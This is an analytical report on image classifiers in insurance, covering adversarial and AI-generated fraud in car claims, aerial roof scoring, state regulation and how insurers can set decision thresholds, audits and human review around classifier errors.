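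The motive is well documented, but the move from manipulating billing codes to manipulating images was a prediction. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) called the imaging scenario explicitly hypothetical and had found no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and listed changes in the data as the first worry. Finlayson also expected doctors to be reluctant to send an outright fake, but thought many might be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several real pictures.

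The argument only partly applies to car claims. A car owner and an insurer have opposed interests, just as a clinic and an insurer do, and people can disagree about a faint scratch as they can about a mole. But in 2019 the main alternative to subtly altering a photo was to submit a photo of something else. Image generators now provide another option, so dishonest claimants have less reason to use perturbations than the *Science* article suggested.

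### The car claim as an analogy

Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, extend the warning to cars. They argue, by analogy with a network that misclassified a panda as a gibbon, that a picture of damage "only slightly different from the truth" might make an insurer start paying for much greater damage than the car has. They do not test this on a damage classifier.

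The analogy with the panda attack is reasonable but limited. Damage classifiers are the same kind of network, but the panda attack was white-box and untargeted, and its perturbation did not have to remain effective after the image was saved as a file. A claimant works through an app and needs one particular label, at a probability high enough for the system to pay.

A companion paper, *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023), does contain an experiment, but on mammograms. Its researchers trained a network to separate benign from malignant abnormalities, using a public collection with only 116 pictures of them, and reported a test accuracy of 97%. According to Luciano and colleagues, a small change to a picture then made the network classify a benign tumour as malignant. The experiment repeats the medical argument and adds no evidence about photographs of dents.

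Luciano and colleagues also propose treating attacked pictures as a class the network has never seen, and preparing the network for such classes. This seems to misread the problem, because the attack makes the network confidently place the picture in a class it knows well. They report no test of this defence on attacked claim pictures.

None of the research or industry accounts discussed here describes a confirmed claim that an insurer paid because of an imperceptible perturbation. In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found such attacks in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a research centre at Harvard, said that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside the laboratory. The reinsurer Swiss Re later warned that the risk was growing. PropertyCasualty360's *'Adversarial machine learning' & other potential AI risks* (2023) forecast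 that such attacks could also trigger claims under the professional indemnity policies that insurers sell to other companies, but gave no count of incidents. Successful attacks may have gone unnoticed, but without known cases an insurer has no loss figures to compare with the cost of a defence such as adversarial training.

### Pictures that deceive people too

Evidence of ordinary picture fraud is much easier to find, though the figures rarely separate it from other fraud. The British insurer Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, which it calls a record. That total covers every kind of claims fraud, including staged crashes and inflated injuries. It also includes claims from Direct Line, which Aviva bought that July, so it is not directly comparable with the previous year's total.

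Excluding Direct Line, Aviva says that motor insurance accounted for more than 70% of the fraudulent claims it detected, and that the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%. It also reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, where they show invented accident scenes and damage. Aviva doesn't count these claims separately, so the £233 million can't be used as a measure of fraud involving images.

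Detected fraud also differs from total fraud. An insurer that examines twice as many claims will probably detect more fraud even if its customers are no more dishonest than before. Some "suspect" claims may also have been honest. Estimates of total fraud try to include undetected fraud, so they depend on assumptions. The companion paper by Luciano's group cites an estimate from Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers, that fraud makes up 10% of the total amount of claims, or €13 billion a year. That figure also covers fraud of all kinds.

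Percentages can be even less informative. In *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, Hever (2026) mentions a 300% increase in doctored claim photographs in one year at a major British insurer. That is a fourfold rise, but Hever doesn't say whether it was from 5 to 20 or from 5,000 to 20,000, or what counted as doctored. The National Insurance Crime Bureau, an American anti-fraud body, carries the article on its website, but the figure isn't the bureau's own. Hever's company, UVeye, sells vehicle scanners that it promotes as a remedy.

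The widest recent survey also comes from a vendor. Verisk, which sells data and fraud tools to insurers, questioned 1,000 American consumers and 300 claims professionals between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images*, 36% of the consumers would consider digitally altering a claim photograph or document. The share was 55% in Generation Z, the youngest group, and 12% among baby boomers. The answers about particular edits put this in perspective:

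| Change to a claim picture | Consumers who call it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Adjusting brightness or contrast | 52% |
| Flipping or rotating it, or repairing blur | 41% |
| Cropping out the background | 39% |
| Exaggerating the damage | 15% |
| Creating a picture of damage that never occurred | 13% |

Many of the 36% may have had harmless improvements in mind. Still, about one person in eight saw nothing wrong with inventing damage, which is a lot even if most of them would never do it. Harmless edits can also cause classifier errors. Rotation alone caused many errors in the tests by Engstrom's group, so a customer who straightens a photograph may change the label it receives without meaning to deceive anyone.

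Of the claims professionals, 99% said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered material. This figure does not measure how often such material appears in claims.

### Checking where a picture came from

Insurers can examine the picture, look for a record of its origin or compare it with pictures they already hold. The first approach is image forensics. A camera's sensor and software leave a faint, fairly regular pattern of noise across a photograph, and JPEG compression leaves a grid of small blocks. If someone has changed part of the picture, these patterns may no longer match. Image generators leave statistical regularities of their own, which a network can learn to recognise from examples. Other programs check whether shadows and reflections are consistent.

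A forensic detector of this kind is itself an image classifier, so context shift affects it as well. If it was trained on pictures from last year's generators, its test accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will detect pictures from this year's. Hever and Orr (2025), in *A new wave of vehicle insurance fraud fueled by generative AI*, say that fake damage pictures often evade current forensic methods. They have an interest in saying so, since they propose UVeye's scanners instead, but users have similar complaints. In Verisk's survey, 38% of the professionals said their tools missed too many altered images and documents, and 35% said the tools flagged genuine material as altered. Of those surveyed, 58% felt very confident of detecting edits to real photographs or videos, but only 32% felt very confident of detecting deepfakes.

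These are opinions and don't measure how often a tool is wrong. A user could report false positives from a tool that wrongly flags one photograph in a thousand or from one that wrongly flags one in ten. With 300 respondents, the difference between 38% and 35% is well within the margin of error. None of the insurance figures given here includes an independently measured error rate for detectors of generated pictures. Before relying on such a detector, an insurer would need an independent test on the kind of photographs it receives, after its app has compressed them, with separate results for forged, harmlessly edited and untouched pictures.

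Provenance records let an insurer check whether a photograph has been altered without judging its content. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each medical image when it is captured. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the submitted file's code matches the stored one, nobody has altered the file since capture. An insurer can do the same when customers take photographs inside its app. An open standard called C2PA defines a fuller, signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited.

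A hash would reveal an adversarial change made after capture, however faint, as reliably as it would reveal a painted-in dent. It can't reveal what happened before capture, such as when the door was dented or by whom. A missing record doesn't prove tampering, because most genuine photographs don't have one and ordinary software often removes it. Compression by the app also changes the hash, so the insurer has to calculate it beforehand.

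Hever and Orr propose using a scanner to record the condition of the car itself, instead of recording the photograph. The scanner gives each scan an encrypted fingerprint, which the insurer can later compare with the claim. If a scan from last week shows no dent in a door, a dent claimed there now is not left over from last year. This works only for cars that have already been scanned, and the evidence for it comes from the company that makes the scanners.

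Duplicate search checks whether a genuine photograph has already been used in a paid claim. Finding a new photograph of the same dent is much harder than finding an identical file, as Li, Shen and Dong (2018) showed in *An Anti-fraud System for Car Insurance Claim Based on Visual Evidence*, using 92 damaged cars that they had photographed in car parks. Their program described the damaged area and the whole car as lists of numbers, then ranked the stored pictures by similarity. Using the whole car alone, it put the right car first in 18 of 92 searches (19.6%). Adding the damaged area raised this to 52 of 92 (56.5%). Adding a summary of the car's colours made the results worse, perhaps because many of the cars were similar in colour.

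Current networks would very probably do better, but an insurer also has to search far more than 92 cars. More importantly, every search in this test had a correct match to find, so the experiment does not show how often an honest customer's new scratch would look like a stranger's old one. In a collection of millions of scratches, some will look very much alike. A match is a good reason to compare the dates, number plates and repair bills in both files, but it is not enough on its own to accuse anyone.

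### Genuine photographs called fake

An insurer loses money when it misses a forgery, and an honest customer loses time, a payment or her reputation when it raises a false alarm. Insurers publish the fraud they detect, but a false alarm may never be recognised as one. If the customer gives up after a refusal, the insurer could even count her claim as fraud prevented. In September 2026, O'Hanlon reported a worry that people now dismiss genuine claim footage as AI, but gave no figure for how often this happens.

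How many of the accused are honest depends on the detector and also on how common forgery is. Suppose a detector flags 80% of forged pictures and 3% of genuine ones, and an insurer runs it on 10,000 pictures:

| Forged pictures among the 10,000 | Forged and flagged | Genuine and flagged | Genuine share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 297 | 79% |
| 500 | 400 | 285 | 42% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 240 | 13% |

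A flag from the same detector is probably wrong in the top row and probably right in the bottom row. An insurer that knows only how much fraud it has detected can't tell which row describes its claims. It could find out by having people thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the detector passed.

Software that detects edits may correctly flag a photograph in an honest claim, such as when a driver brightens a picture taken at dusk so that the dent shows up. In Verisk's survey, 53% of insurers' staff believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter claim media don't realise that this may count as fraud. A detector trained on less processed photographs might also mistake a phone's own sharpening and smoothing for tampering, so an insurer should compare false alarm rates across phone models.

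A flag on one photograph can have much wider consequences. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing on American practice, explains that many property policies become void if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact, and that state laws often require insurers to report fraud. Aviva says it rejects the entire claim when it finds exaggeration in an otherwise legitimate home claim. These rules make sense when the customer has lied, but if the flag is a false alarm, she could lose the whole claim and perhaps her cover, and come under suspicion from the authorities.

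The rules depend on whether the claimant intended to deceive, which no image detector measures. Debevoise says insurers hesitate to refuse a claim completely partly because it is hard to prove deception rather than a mistake or an aggressive estimate. Without definitive proof, they often pay the undisputed amount and refuse only the inflated part. The firm also warns insurers against overcorrecting, which would slow legitimate claims or wrongly deny them.

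Most of the recommended checks let an honest customer show that her claim is genuine. An insurer can ask for the original file, for photographs from several angles with an object of known size beside the damage, or for a live video call in which a claims handler directs the camera. A driver with a real dent can usually meet such a request within minutes. The insurer can also send someone to inspect the car, which provides the best evidence if the damage hasn't been repaired yet.

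## Aerial images in home insurance

A home insurer can buy pictures of a customer's roof from a company that uses satellites, aircraft or drones, instead of asking her for a photograph. Software can then rate the roof's condition from these images. Because the customer has no part in taking the pictures and may never see them, the main risk is ordinary error rather than attack. An error can lead to an adverse action, which is a decision against the customer, such as refusing to renew her policy.

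### How a roof gets its score

Vendors' systems differ, but they generally work like this:

1. A camera on a satellite, aircraft or drone photographs a large area.
2. Software lines the picture up with a map and works out which roof belongs to the insured address.
3. Image models outline the roof and mark what they find there, such as missing shingles, stains, standing water or overhanging branches.
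4. Another model or a formula combines these findings into a roof-condition score.
5. The insurer's own rule turns the score into an action.

The scores can influence the terms a customer gets, which homes insurers inspect and how they sort claims, according to Carrier Management's overview for insurers, *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026). The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation notes in *Use of Aerial Imagery by Property & Casualty Insurers* (2026) that some insurers also use a roof score to set the premium.

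Suppose an insurer uses a roof score from 0 to 100, renewing automatically at 60 or above, sending an inspector between 30 and 59, and refusing renewal below 30. If a long shadow lowers a roof's score from 33 to 28, the owner gets a refusal instead of an inspection. If the insurer used the score to set premiums, the same five-point error might add only a few dollars, but the owner would be less likely to discover it. A refusal normally comes with a notice and a reason, while a premium can rise for many reasons at once.

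The harm from a wrong score also depends on whether the insurer inspects the roof before acting on the score. The Connecticut Insurance Department's consumer guide, *Understanding How Insurers Evaluate Roof Risk*, describes aerial images as a screening tool that a physical inspection may follow. With an inspection, a wrong score leads to an unnecessary visit, but without one the customer can lose her coverage.

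### Errors of reading, data and matching

Only some of the published errors are failures of image classification:

| Problem | Type of error | Would a better classifier help? |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow looks like a branch or a hole | Classifier | Yes |
| A stain counts as decay | Classifier or insurer's rule | Only if the classifier confused the two |
| Trees hide part of the roof | Data | Only by declining to give a score |
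| The picture is too coarse | Data | Very little |
| The picture is out of date | Data | No |
| The picture shows another building | Matching | No |

A California legislative analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1559* (2026), describes an insurer's warning about "hanging tree limbs" that turned out to be shadows. A classifier could make this mistake, but the analysis does not establish whether software or a person made it.

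In *Underwriting Action Based on Roof Condition and Use of Aerial Imagery* (2024), the Connecticut Insurance Department reports that it examined complaints and the related aerial images, and found that insurers had refused renewals over natural discolouration and streaking, although the images did not definitively show material damage. If a classifier correctly labels streaks but the insurer's rule treats them as evidence of a failing roof, the insurer has to change the rule, because the classifier has made no error.

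Standing water can mislead in the same way. Connecticut accepts ponding as a reason for action because it can indicate a real defect. But according to the California analysis, a San Francisco homeowner lost her renewal over a picture of water on her roof taken immediately after a rainstorm. The label "water" was correct, but a second picture from a dry day could have shown whether the water remained.

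Resolution limits what a classifier can detect. Vendors state it as ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), by the imaging company Nearmap, recommends a maximum of 7.5 cm for images used to refuse renewal, and compares a picture at 4.3 cm with one at 15 cm. A missing piece of shingle measuring 30 by 13 cm would cover about 21 pixels at 4.3 cm, 7 at 7.5 cm and fewer than 2 at 15 cm. At 30 cm, roughly the resolution of the sharpest commercial satellites, it would cover less than half a pixel. Nearmap sells high-resolution pictures and would gain from a strict limit, but the arithmetic supports its point that coarse pictures can't reliably show small defects.

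Old pictures cause errors even if they are sharp and the classifier labels them correctly. The California analysis cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of refusals based on photographs two to three years old, which would not show a roof replaced since then. It also describes a resident of Monterey County whose insurer relied on pictures of a neighbour's house. If a vendor tests its classifier only on recent pictures of the correct house, the reported accuracy will not reflect either kind of error.

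### New places and new disasters

Aerial classifiers are also subject to context shift, like the wildlife classifiers that made more than twice as many errors at new camera sites. The main public test data comes from disaster response, not insurance renewals. The xBD dataset, released in 2019, pairs satellite images taken before and after hurricanes, wildfires and other disasters. It labels hundreds of thousands of buildings on a four-step scale, from no damage to destroyed.

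In *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection* (2020), Benson and Ecker tested two competitive damage models on disasters absent from their training images. Performance dropped substantially. Results on familiar disasters also did not predict results on new ones, so a buyer could not have used the usual test scores to pick the better model for the next storm.

These results are from 2020, and newer models may perform better. Assessing disaster damage also differs from scoring roofs for renewal. A collapsed house is easier to see than worn shingles, but an insurer can collect pictures of ordinary roofs for years, while a disaster team has to work with images of the latest storm's damage. The findings are a good reason to test a roof classifier on whole regions that were missing from its training set, but they can't be used to estimate its error rate.

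Differences in roofing materials are one reason a classifier could make errors in a new region. According to Connecticut's guide, insurers commonly stop accepting asphalt, wood or rubber roofs at 15 to 20 years, but generally treat tile and slate as lasting a lifetime. A classifier trained where slate is rare might mistake an old slate roof for an asphalt one. The insurer could then refuse a sound roof because of its age, even if the classifier had correctly found no damage.

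### What the disputed cases show

For *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* (2025), reporters at KUT News, Austin's public radio station, read six case files on some of these disputes from the state insurance department, which had received at least a dozen complaints since 2023. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1082* (2025) records a California case first reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. The table adds the two California cases from the legislative analysis.

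| Home | Insurer | Insurer's objection | What emerged later | Who or what misread the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, 2023 | Nationwide | Discoloured roof in "poor condition" | The roof was a year old | An employee read the wrong report |
| Near Galveston, 2023 | State Farm | Roof needed replacing | A roofer said it needed only a scrub | Not established |
| Austin, 2025 | Travelers | Trees too close to the roof | The owner had them pruned | No misreading shown |
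| Northern California, 2024 | CSAA | Roof at the end of its life | An independent inspection suggested ten more years | Not established |
| San Francisco | Not named | Water on the roof | It had just rained | Not established |
| Monterey County | Not named | Not stated | The pictures showed a neighbour's house | Wrong match, cause not established |

The Nationwide case has the clearest explanation. The homeowner learned about the loss of coverage from the mortgage company, which had taken out replacement insurance and charged $156 for the month. Two months after the complaint, Nationwide told the state that an underwriting associate had looked at the wrong aerial report, and that the right one would not have justified any action. KUT could not establish whether the wrong report showed an older picture of the same house or a different house. Nationwide uses software from CAPE Analytics, which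 rates roofs from aerial pictures, but it attributed the mistake to the associate.

State Farm also uses CAPE, according to its state filings. The homeowner near Galveston repeatedly asked for the report and pictures used in the decision, and State Farm replied that it did not have to provide inspection reports. The company agreed to renew the policy after the state got involved. A classifier or an employee may have mistaken dirt for damage, but the published account doesn't show which.

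The Travelers case is weak evidence that aerial images were misread. Tracy Gartenmann, the homeowner, paid $3,000 to have the trees cut back, and the company renewed her policy days before it expired. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, lists this as an "AI-flagged" warning that she paid to contest. But the money went to pruning, and KUT did not report that software had flagged her trees or that the pictures were wrong.

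The database entry is more tentative about Cindy Picos, the homeowner in Northern California, and describes the AI analysis only as "purported". It lists AI as the main cause, but a program assigned that category. CSAA would not show Picos the pictures or reverse its decision after the independent inspection. The inspection is good evidence against CSAA's conclusion, although the insurer may have applied a stricter standard than the inspector.

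None of the six cases establishes that a classifier misread a roof, but they don't rule it out either, because some customers never saw the picture or the score. The cases also don't show how common errors are. A dozen complaints is few for a state as large as Texas, but customers who don't know that an insurer used an aerial picture have little reason to complain about it.

### The insurers' case

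Without aerial images, insurers would often not inspect a home at all. Sending people from house to house is slow, and the Insurance Council of Texas, a trade association, told KUT that aerial images let insurers cover a large area. The industry argues that the savings help hold down premiums. Insurers also told California legislators that aerial images save inspectors from having to climb roofs and are less intrusive than a visit because nobody enters the home.

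After a storm, an insurer can compare new aerial pictures with earlier ones to find the worst damage and send staff there first. According to Carrier Management's overview, such comparisons can also speed up payments and expose claims for damage that was already there. Between storms, the insurer can use pictures to spot a new pool or outbuilding and correct outdated records. These uses benefit honest customers too, as long as the picture shows the right house and the insurer checks doubtful findings.

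A manual from the vendor CAPE, which an insurer filed in Texas in 2024, calls aerial roof ratings a "low-cost" alternative to visits. It says that drive-by or on-site inspections typically give a more detailed analysis of minor defects and are certain to reflect the roof's current condition. The manual seems to describe an older version of the software, though KUT found that insurers were still using it. A newer classifier may detect more, but it can't detect changes to the roof since the picture was taken.

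Aerial pictures are therefore easiest to defend as a way to choose which homes to inspect. To justify refusing a renewal on a score alone, an insurer would need measured error rates for the roofs it insures, and none of the industry statements described here includes any. The rate at which Texan insurers refused to renew home policies almost doubled between 2020 and 2023, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the pictures, because extreme weather and costlier damage were also pushing insurers to reduce their risk.

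### What five states require

State regulators accept aerial imagery but limit what insurers may conclude from it. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery* sets out that state's position. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner said that some pictures behind adverse actions "barely identify the structure of the home". The details below on Kentucky's March 2026 bulletin come from PropertyCasualty360, and those on Tennessee's April 2026 bulletin come from Insurance Journal's *Another State, Tennessee, Warns Insurers About the Proper Use of Drone Images* (2026). A dash means that the notice, or the report of it, doesn't address the point.

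| | Connecticut | Pennsylvania | Kentucky | Tennessee | Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of pictures | – | – | 12 months at most for drone and aircraft pictures | Warning about old pictures, no fixed limit | Over 24 months usually unsuitable |
| Cosmetic marks | No ground for refusing renewal | Not enough alone | Not enough alone | – | Not enough alone |
| Physical inspection | This or a roofer's report, unless damage is unequivocal | Required to confirm damage | Further investigation if the only evidence is a satellite picture | This or other evidence if the picture is uncertain | This or other evidence if the picture is inconclusive |
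| Access to pictures | – | – | On request | On request | On request |
| Dispute or repair | Owner may submit a roofer's report | Chance to challenge or repair before losing cover | Insurer may have to show independent confirmation after a complaint | State and owner may see the evidence after a complaint | Prompt review of the owner's evidence and a chance to correct errors |

Kentucky has the strictest rules on image quality. Insurers there may not cancel a policy, refuse renewal or deny a claim based solely on a satellite image. They may rely solely on drone or aircraft images, but only if a person can see the defect in them and a written summary explains which conditions violate the insurer's guidelines. These requirements would expose many classifier errors, because an insurer could not simply cite a low score.

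An insurer can still match a clear picture to the wrong house. Connecticut allows insurers to act on pictures that "unequivocally" show material damage, and a sharp picture of a neighbour's ruined roof can meet that standard. The insured homeowner would probably spot the mistake at once if she saw the picture. Connecticut requires insurers to give specific reasons in their notice, but she could not tell from a reason such as "missing shingles" that the insurer had the wrong house.

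Age limits can also let outdated pictures through. A picture taken 18 months ago meets Vermont's 24-month guideline but would not show a roof replaced a year ago. Vermont separately says that owners must be able to correct information, and its example is a roof replaced after the picture was taken. Its on-site inspections may use drones, and a new flight over the right address would reveal both an outdated picture and one matched to the wrong house.

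Two of the states also regulate the reasoning behind a decision. Connecticut requires insurers to file their rules on roof age and condition, and approves only those that are reasonably predictive of future losses. In Pennsylvania, an insurer can end a policy that has run for at least 60 days only if it proves, rather than merely suspects, that the risk has increased substantially. A low roof score would not by itself prove that.

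Most of these documents explain how existing law applies to aerial images, and parts of them are only advice. Vermont, for example, calls it "best practice" for insurers to tell customers about the images behind a refusal. Customers who aren't told may not know to use their right to request copies.

### The NCOIL draft and California's bills

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) writes model laws that states can adopt or change. Its property insurance committee narrowly rejected an earlier model law on aerial images. According to NCOIL's *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2026), Representative Matt Lehman then proposed a new one based on an Indiana law he had sponsored. At the same meeting in June, the director of United Policyholders, a consumer group, counted 14 state bulletins on the subject.

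The 18 May draft of NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026) requires the images to be no more than 24 months old. The insurer must explain in the refusal notice how to request copies, and must provide an appeal process and time for repairs. If the owner proves that she has fixed the problem, the insurer must offer renewal unless it has an unrelated reason to refuse. The draft does not require a physical inspection or restrict the use of cosmetic marks.

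Its biggest weakness is that it applies only when aerial pictures are the "sole reason" for the refusal. An insurer that cited both a low roof score and the roof's recorded age could argue that none of the safeguards applied, even if the score was decisive. Lehman acknowledged concerns about this wording and said he liked Georgia's recent law, which went somewhat further than Indiana's. The version that Georgia's Senate passed, the *Insurers' Use of Aerial or Satellite Images Act*, gives homeowners 60 days to correct problems.

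Nearmap asked NCOIL to shorten the age limit for pictures to nine months, so that every picture would come from the policy period under review. Nearmap said this was feasible because urban and suburban areas usually get new pictures more than once a year. A short limit may be harder to meet in rural areas, where insurers would have to pay for new flights or send inspectors.

Lehman hoped for a vote at NCOIL's July meeting in Boston or, failing that, in the autumn. In a release after the meeting, NCOIL (2026) listed aerial imaging among the agenda topics and said that development had "started and continued" on several model laws, which suggests the act was still a draft in July. Even if NCOIL adopted the model, it would not bind any insurer until a state passed it.

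California's AB 1559 would have gone further, covering decisions based "in whole or in part" on an aerial picture and barring pictures more than 180 days old unless an inspection or another recent check had confirmed the problem. Insurers would have had to enclose the picture with the refusal, and owners could have demanded a physical inspection. After the analytics company Verisk objected to an earlier bill, the author exempted older pictures used only to develop models of wildfire and other catastrophe risk.

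The Assembly passed AB 1559 77 to 0 in May 2026, and a Senate committee approved it 6 to 0 on 10 June. CalMatters lists no later action, and the 2025–2026 session has ended, so the bill appears to have lapsed. A nearly identical bill had stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in 2025.

A different Californian bill did become law. The governor signed it on 27 September, and GovBuddy's *SB 1301* (2026), a legislative tracker's record, gives the text. From January 2028, insurers must explain in detail why they refuse to renew a policy and let the owner dispute inaccurate information. If the dispute concerns the property's condition, the owner can request an on-site inspection. These rights apply however the insurer obtained its information, so they also cover decisions based on aerial images.

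However, the duty to hand over pictures covers only "nonaerial imagery". An owner in Cindy Picos's position could demand an inspection but would have no right under this law to see the aerial photograph. The owner would have a stronger defence if the insurer objected only to the roof's age, because the insurer could not then refuse renewal if an independent inspection, which the owner pays for, confirmed at least five more years of useful life.

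## Designing decisions around classifier errors

Inspections on request, which California will require from 2028, correct errors after the insurer has acted on them. Insurers can also design their decisions so that fewer errors reach customers, but to do that they need to know how many errors to expect.

### From error rates to wrong decisions

Suppose an insurer runs a roof classifier on 100,000 homes, and 5% of the roofs are bad enough to justify refusing renewal. The classifier flags 90% of the bad roofs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the sound ones (its specificity). In winter, long shadows on the roofs reduce specificity to 90%.

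| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad roofs flagged | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Bad roofs missed | 500 | 500 |
| Sound roofs flagged | 4,750 | 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 32% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.75% | 90% |

Even before the shift, more than half of the flags are wrong, because there are 19 sound roofs for every bad one. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate, slightly better than the classifier's 94.75%. The shift lowers accuracy by less than five points but doubles the number of owners at risk of a wrongful refusal.

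If b is the share of bad roofs, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

s·b / (s·b + (1 − t)·(1 − b))

The result depends heavily on b, as with the damaged doors in renewal photographs. If a vendor tested the same classifier on equal numbers of bad and sound roofs, 95% of its flags would be right.

### Who pays for which error

Raising the threshold for a flag spares more sound roofs but misses more bad ones. The best threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a roof is bad, W the cost of refusing a sound roof and M the cost of renewing a bad one. Refusal has the lower expected cost when

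p > W / (W + M)

The car insurer in the earlier example refuses a claim automatically once the probability of "no damage" reaches 0.95. By the same formula, that threshold makes sense if a wrongful refusal is 19 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

Suppose an insurer loses $200 of profit when it refuses to renew a policy on a sound roof, and $1,800 in extra claims when it renews one on a bad roof. Counting only its own money, it should refuse when the probability that the roof is bad is above 10%. But if refused, the owner of a sound roof might pay $1,500 for a roofer's report and a more expensive policy elsewhere. Including that cost raises the threshold to 49%.

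An inspection changes the choice again. If it costs $100 and always gives the right answer, an insurer that counts only its own costs should renew without a visit below about 6%, inspect between 6% and 50%, and refuse outright above 50%. Once the owner's costs count too, it should inspect all the way up to 94%. The totals for all flagged roofs are as follows:

| Treatment of flagged roofs | Insurer's cost | Cost to owners of sound roofs |
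|---|---|---|
| Refuse all, specificity 95% | $950,000 | $7.1 million |
| Inspect all, specificity 95% | $925,000 | None |
| Refuse all, specificity 90% | $1.9 million | $14.3 million |
| Inspect all, specificity 90% | $1.4 million | None |

Before the shift, inspecting saves the insurer only $25,000, and would save it nothing if each visit cost $3 more. It saves the owners $7.1 million. An insurer could therefore skip inspections without noticing any loss, which is a good reason for the inspection rules that some states apply to aerial images. Insurers can fairly reply that other customers pay for missed bad roofs through their premiums. That justifies counting M in full, but not leaving out the owner's costs.

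All of these thresholds assume that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, so that about half of the roofs scored at 50% are bad. Raw probabilities are often miscalibrated, and a context shift can make calibrated ones inaccurate. The insurer has to check them against inspected roofs.

### What each safeguard catches

No single check outside the model covers every failure.

| Safeguard | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
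|---|---|---|
| Second picture or live capture | A passing shadow, rain, blur, or a file altered after capture | Whatever misleads the classifier in every picture, such as an unfamiliar roofing material |
| Independent evidence, such as an inspection or a repair bill | Forged, outdated or mismatched pictures, as well as classifier errors | Damage that somebody repaired before the visit; forged paperwork |
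| Human review of adverse actions | Errors that people can see, including most adversarial examples | Good forgeries, and errors that the reviewer accepts from the score |
| Random audits | Errors in cases that nobody questioned, including missed bad roofs | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Monitoring for shift | A new season, region or camera; a vendor's update | A few altered pictures among thousands |
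| Appeal | A picture of the wrong house, or a roof replaced since | Errors in the customer's favour, and errors she never hears about |

A second picture helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the insurer acts only if the classifier flags a roof in two pictures taken on different days. With independent errors, the 4,750 wrong flags would fall to about 240, although the classifier would also miss another 450 bad roofs. But if half of the wrong flags came from lasting features, such as harmless stains, about 2,400 roofs would be wrongly flagged again. A second picture from a different angle, or a visit, is more likely to avoid repeating these errors than another picture from the same aircraft.

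For car insurance claims, live capture removes the easiest route for a computed attack, because the claimant can't upload a file that software has altered. She could still put a printed patch beside the door, but a claims handler on a video call would probably ask about it.

Random audits are the only safeguard in the table that measures error rates directly. If the insurer inspects 400 randomly chosen flagged roofs, it can estimate the share of flags that are correct to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 49% to 32%. Missed bad roofs are much harder to count because only 500 of the 90,750 unflagged roofs are bad. Inspecting 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged roofs would find five or six bad ones on average, and anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. The insurer still has to sample some unflagged roofs, since otherwise it could reduce wrong flags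 by flagging fewer roofs and not notice the bad ones it missed.

Monitoring is cheaper because it needs no inspections. The insurer can track the share of pictures flagged, or the rejection scores described earlier, for each region, season and type of camera. In the example, the shift raises the number of flags from 9,250 to 14,000. A hailstorm that raised the share of bad roofs from 5% to 10.6% would produce the same increase. The insurer can't tell the two apart from the count alone, and if it wrongly assumed hail, it would refuse thousands of sound roofs. An alarm should therefore trigger a small audit first.

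Appeals bring in facts that the pictures don't contain, but they are a poor measure of error. If one in ten of the 4,750 wrongly refused owners appealed, the insurer would hear from 475. Those owners would tend to be the ones with time to gather evidence and a notice specific enough to dispute, so a low appeal rate may reflect vague notices rather than few errors.

### When the reviewer defers to the score

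Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, told state regulators in August 2026 that the most consistent answer he gets from insurers about governance is that a human is in the loop. The minutes, published as the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), record that he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation.

Human review corrects more errors when the reviewer judges the picture instead of relying on the classifier's score. Suppose a reviewer who studies every picture would overturn 80% of the 4,750 wrong flags, leaving 950. If she studies the picture in only one file in four and accepts the score in the rest, 3,800 remain. In either case, the insurer could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every refusal.

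Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group was right only about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect on roof reviewers could be smaller, since about half of the flags in the example are wrong and people may learn to distrust a tool that errs so often. It could also be larger, because radiologists read images for a living and many underwriters don't.

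Imsirovic's test of a meaningful review is whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. A context shift that produces more flags leaves less time for each one. At ten minutes a file, 9,250 flags take about 1,540 hours. If the same staff must review 14,000 flags in those hours, they have 6.6 minutes for each, while more of the flags are wrong.

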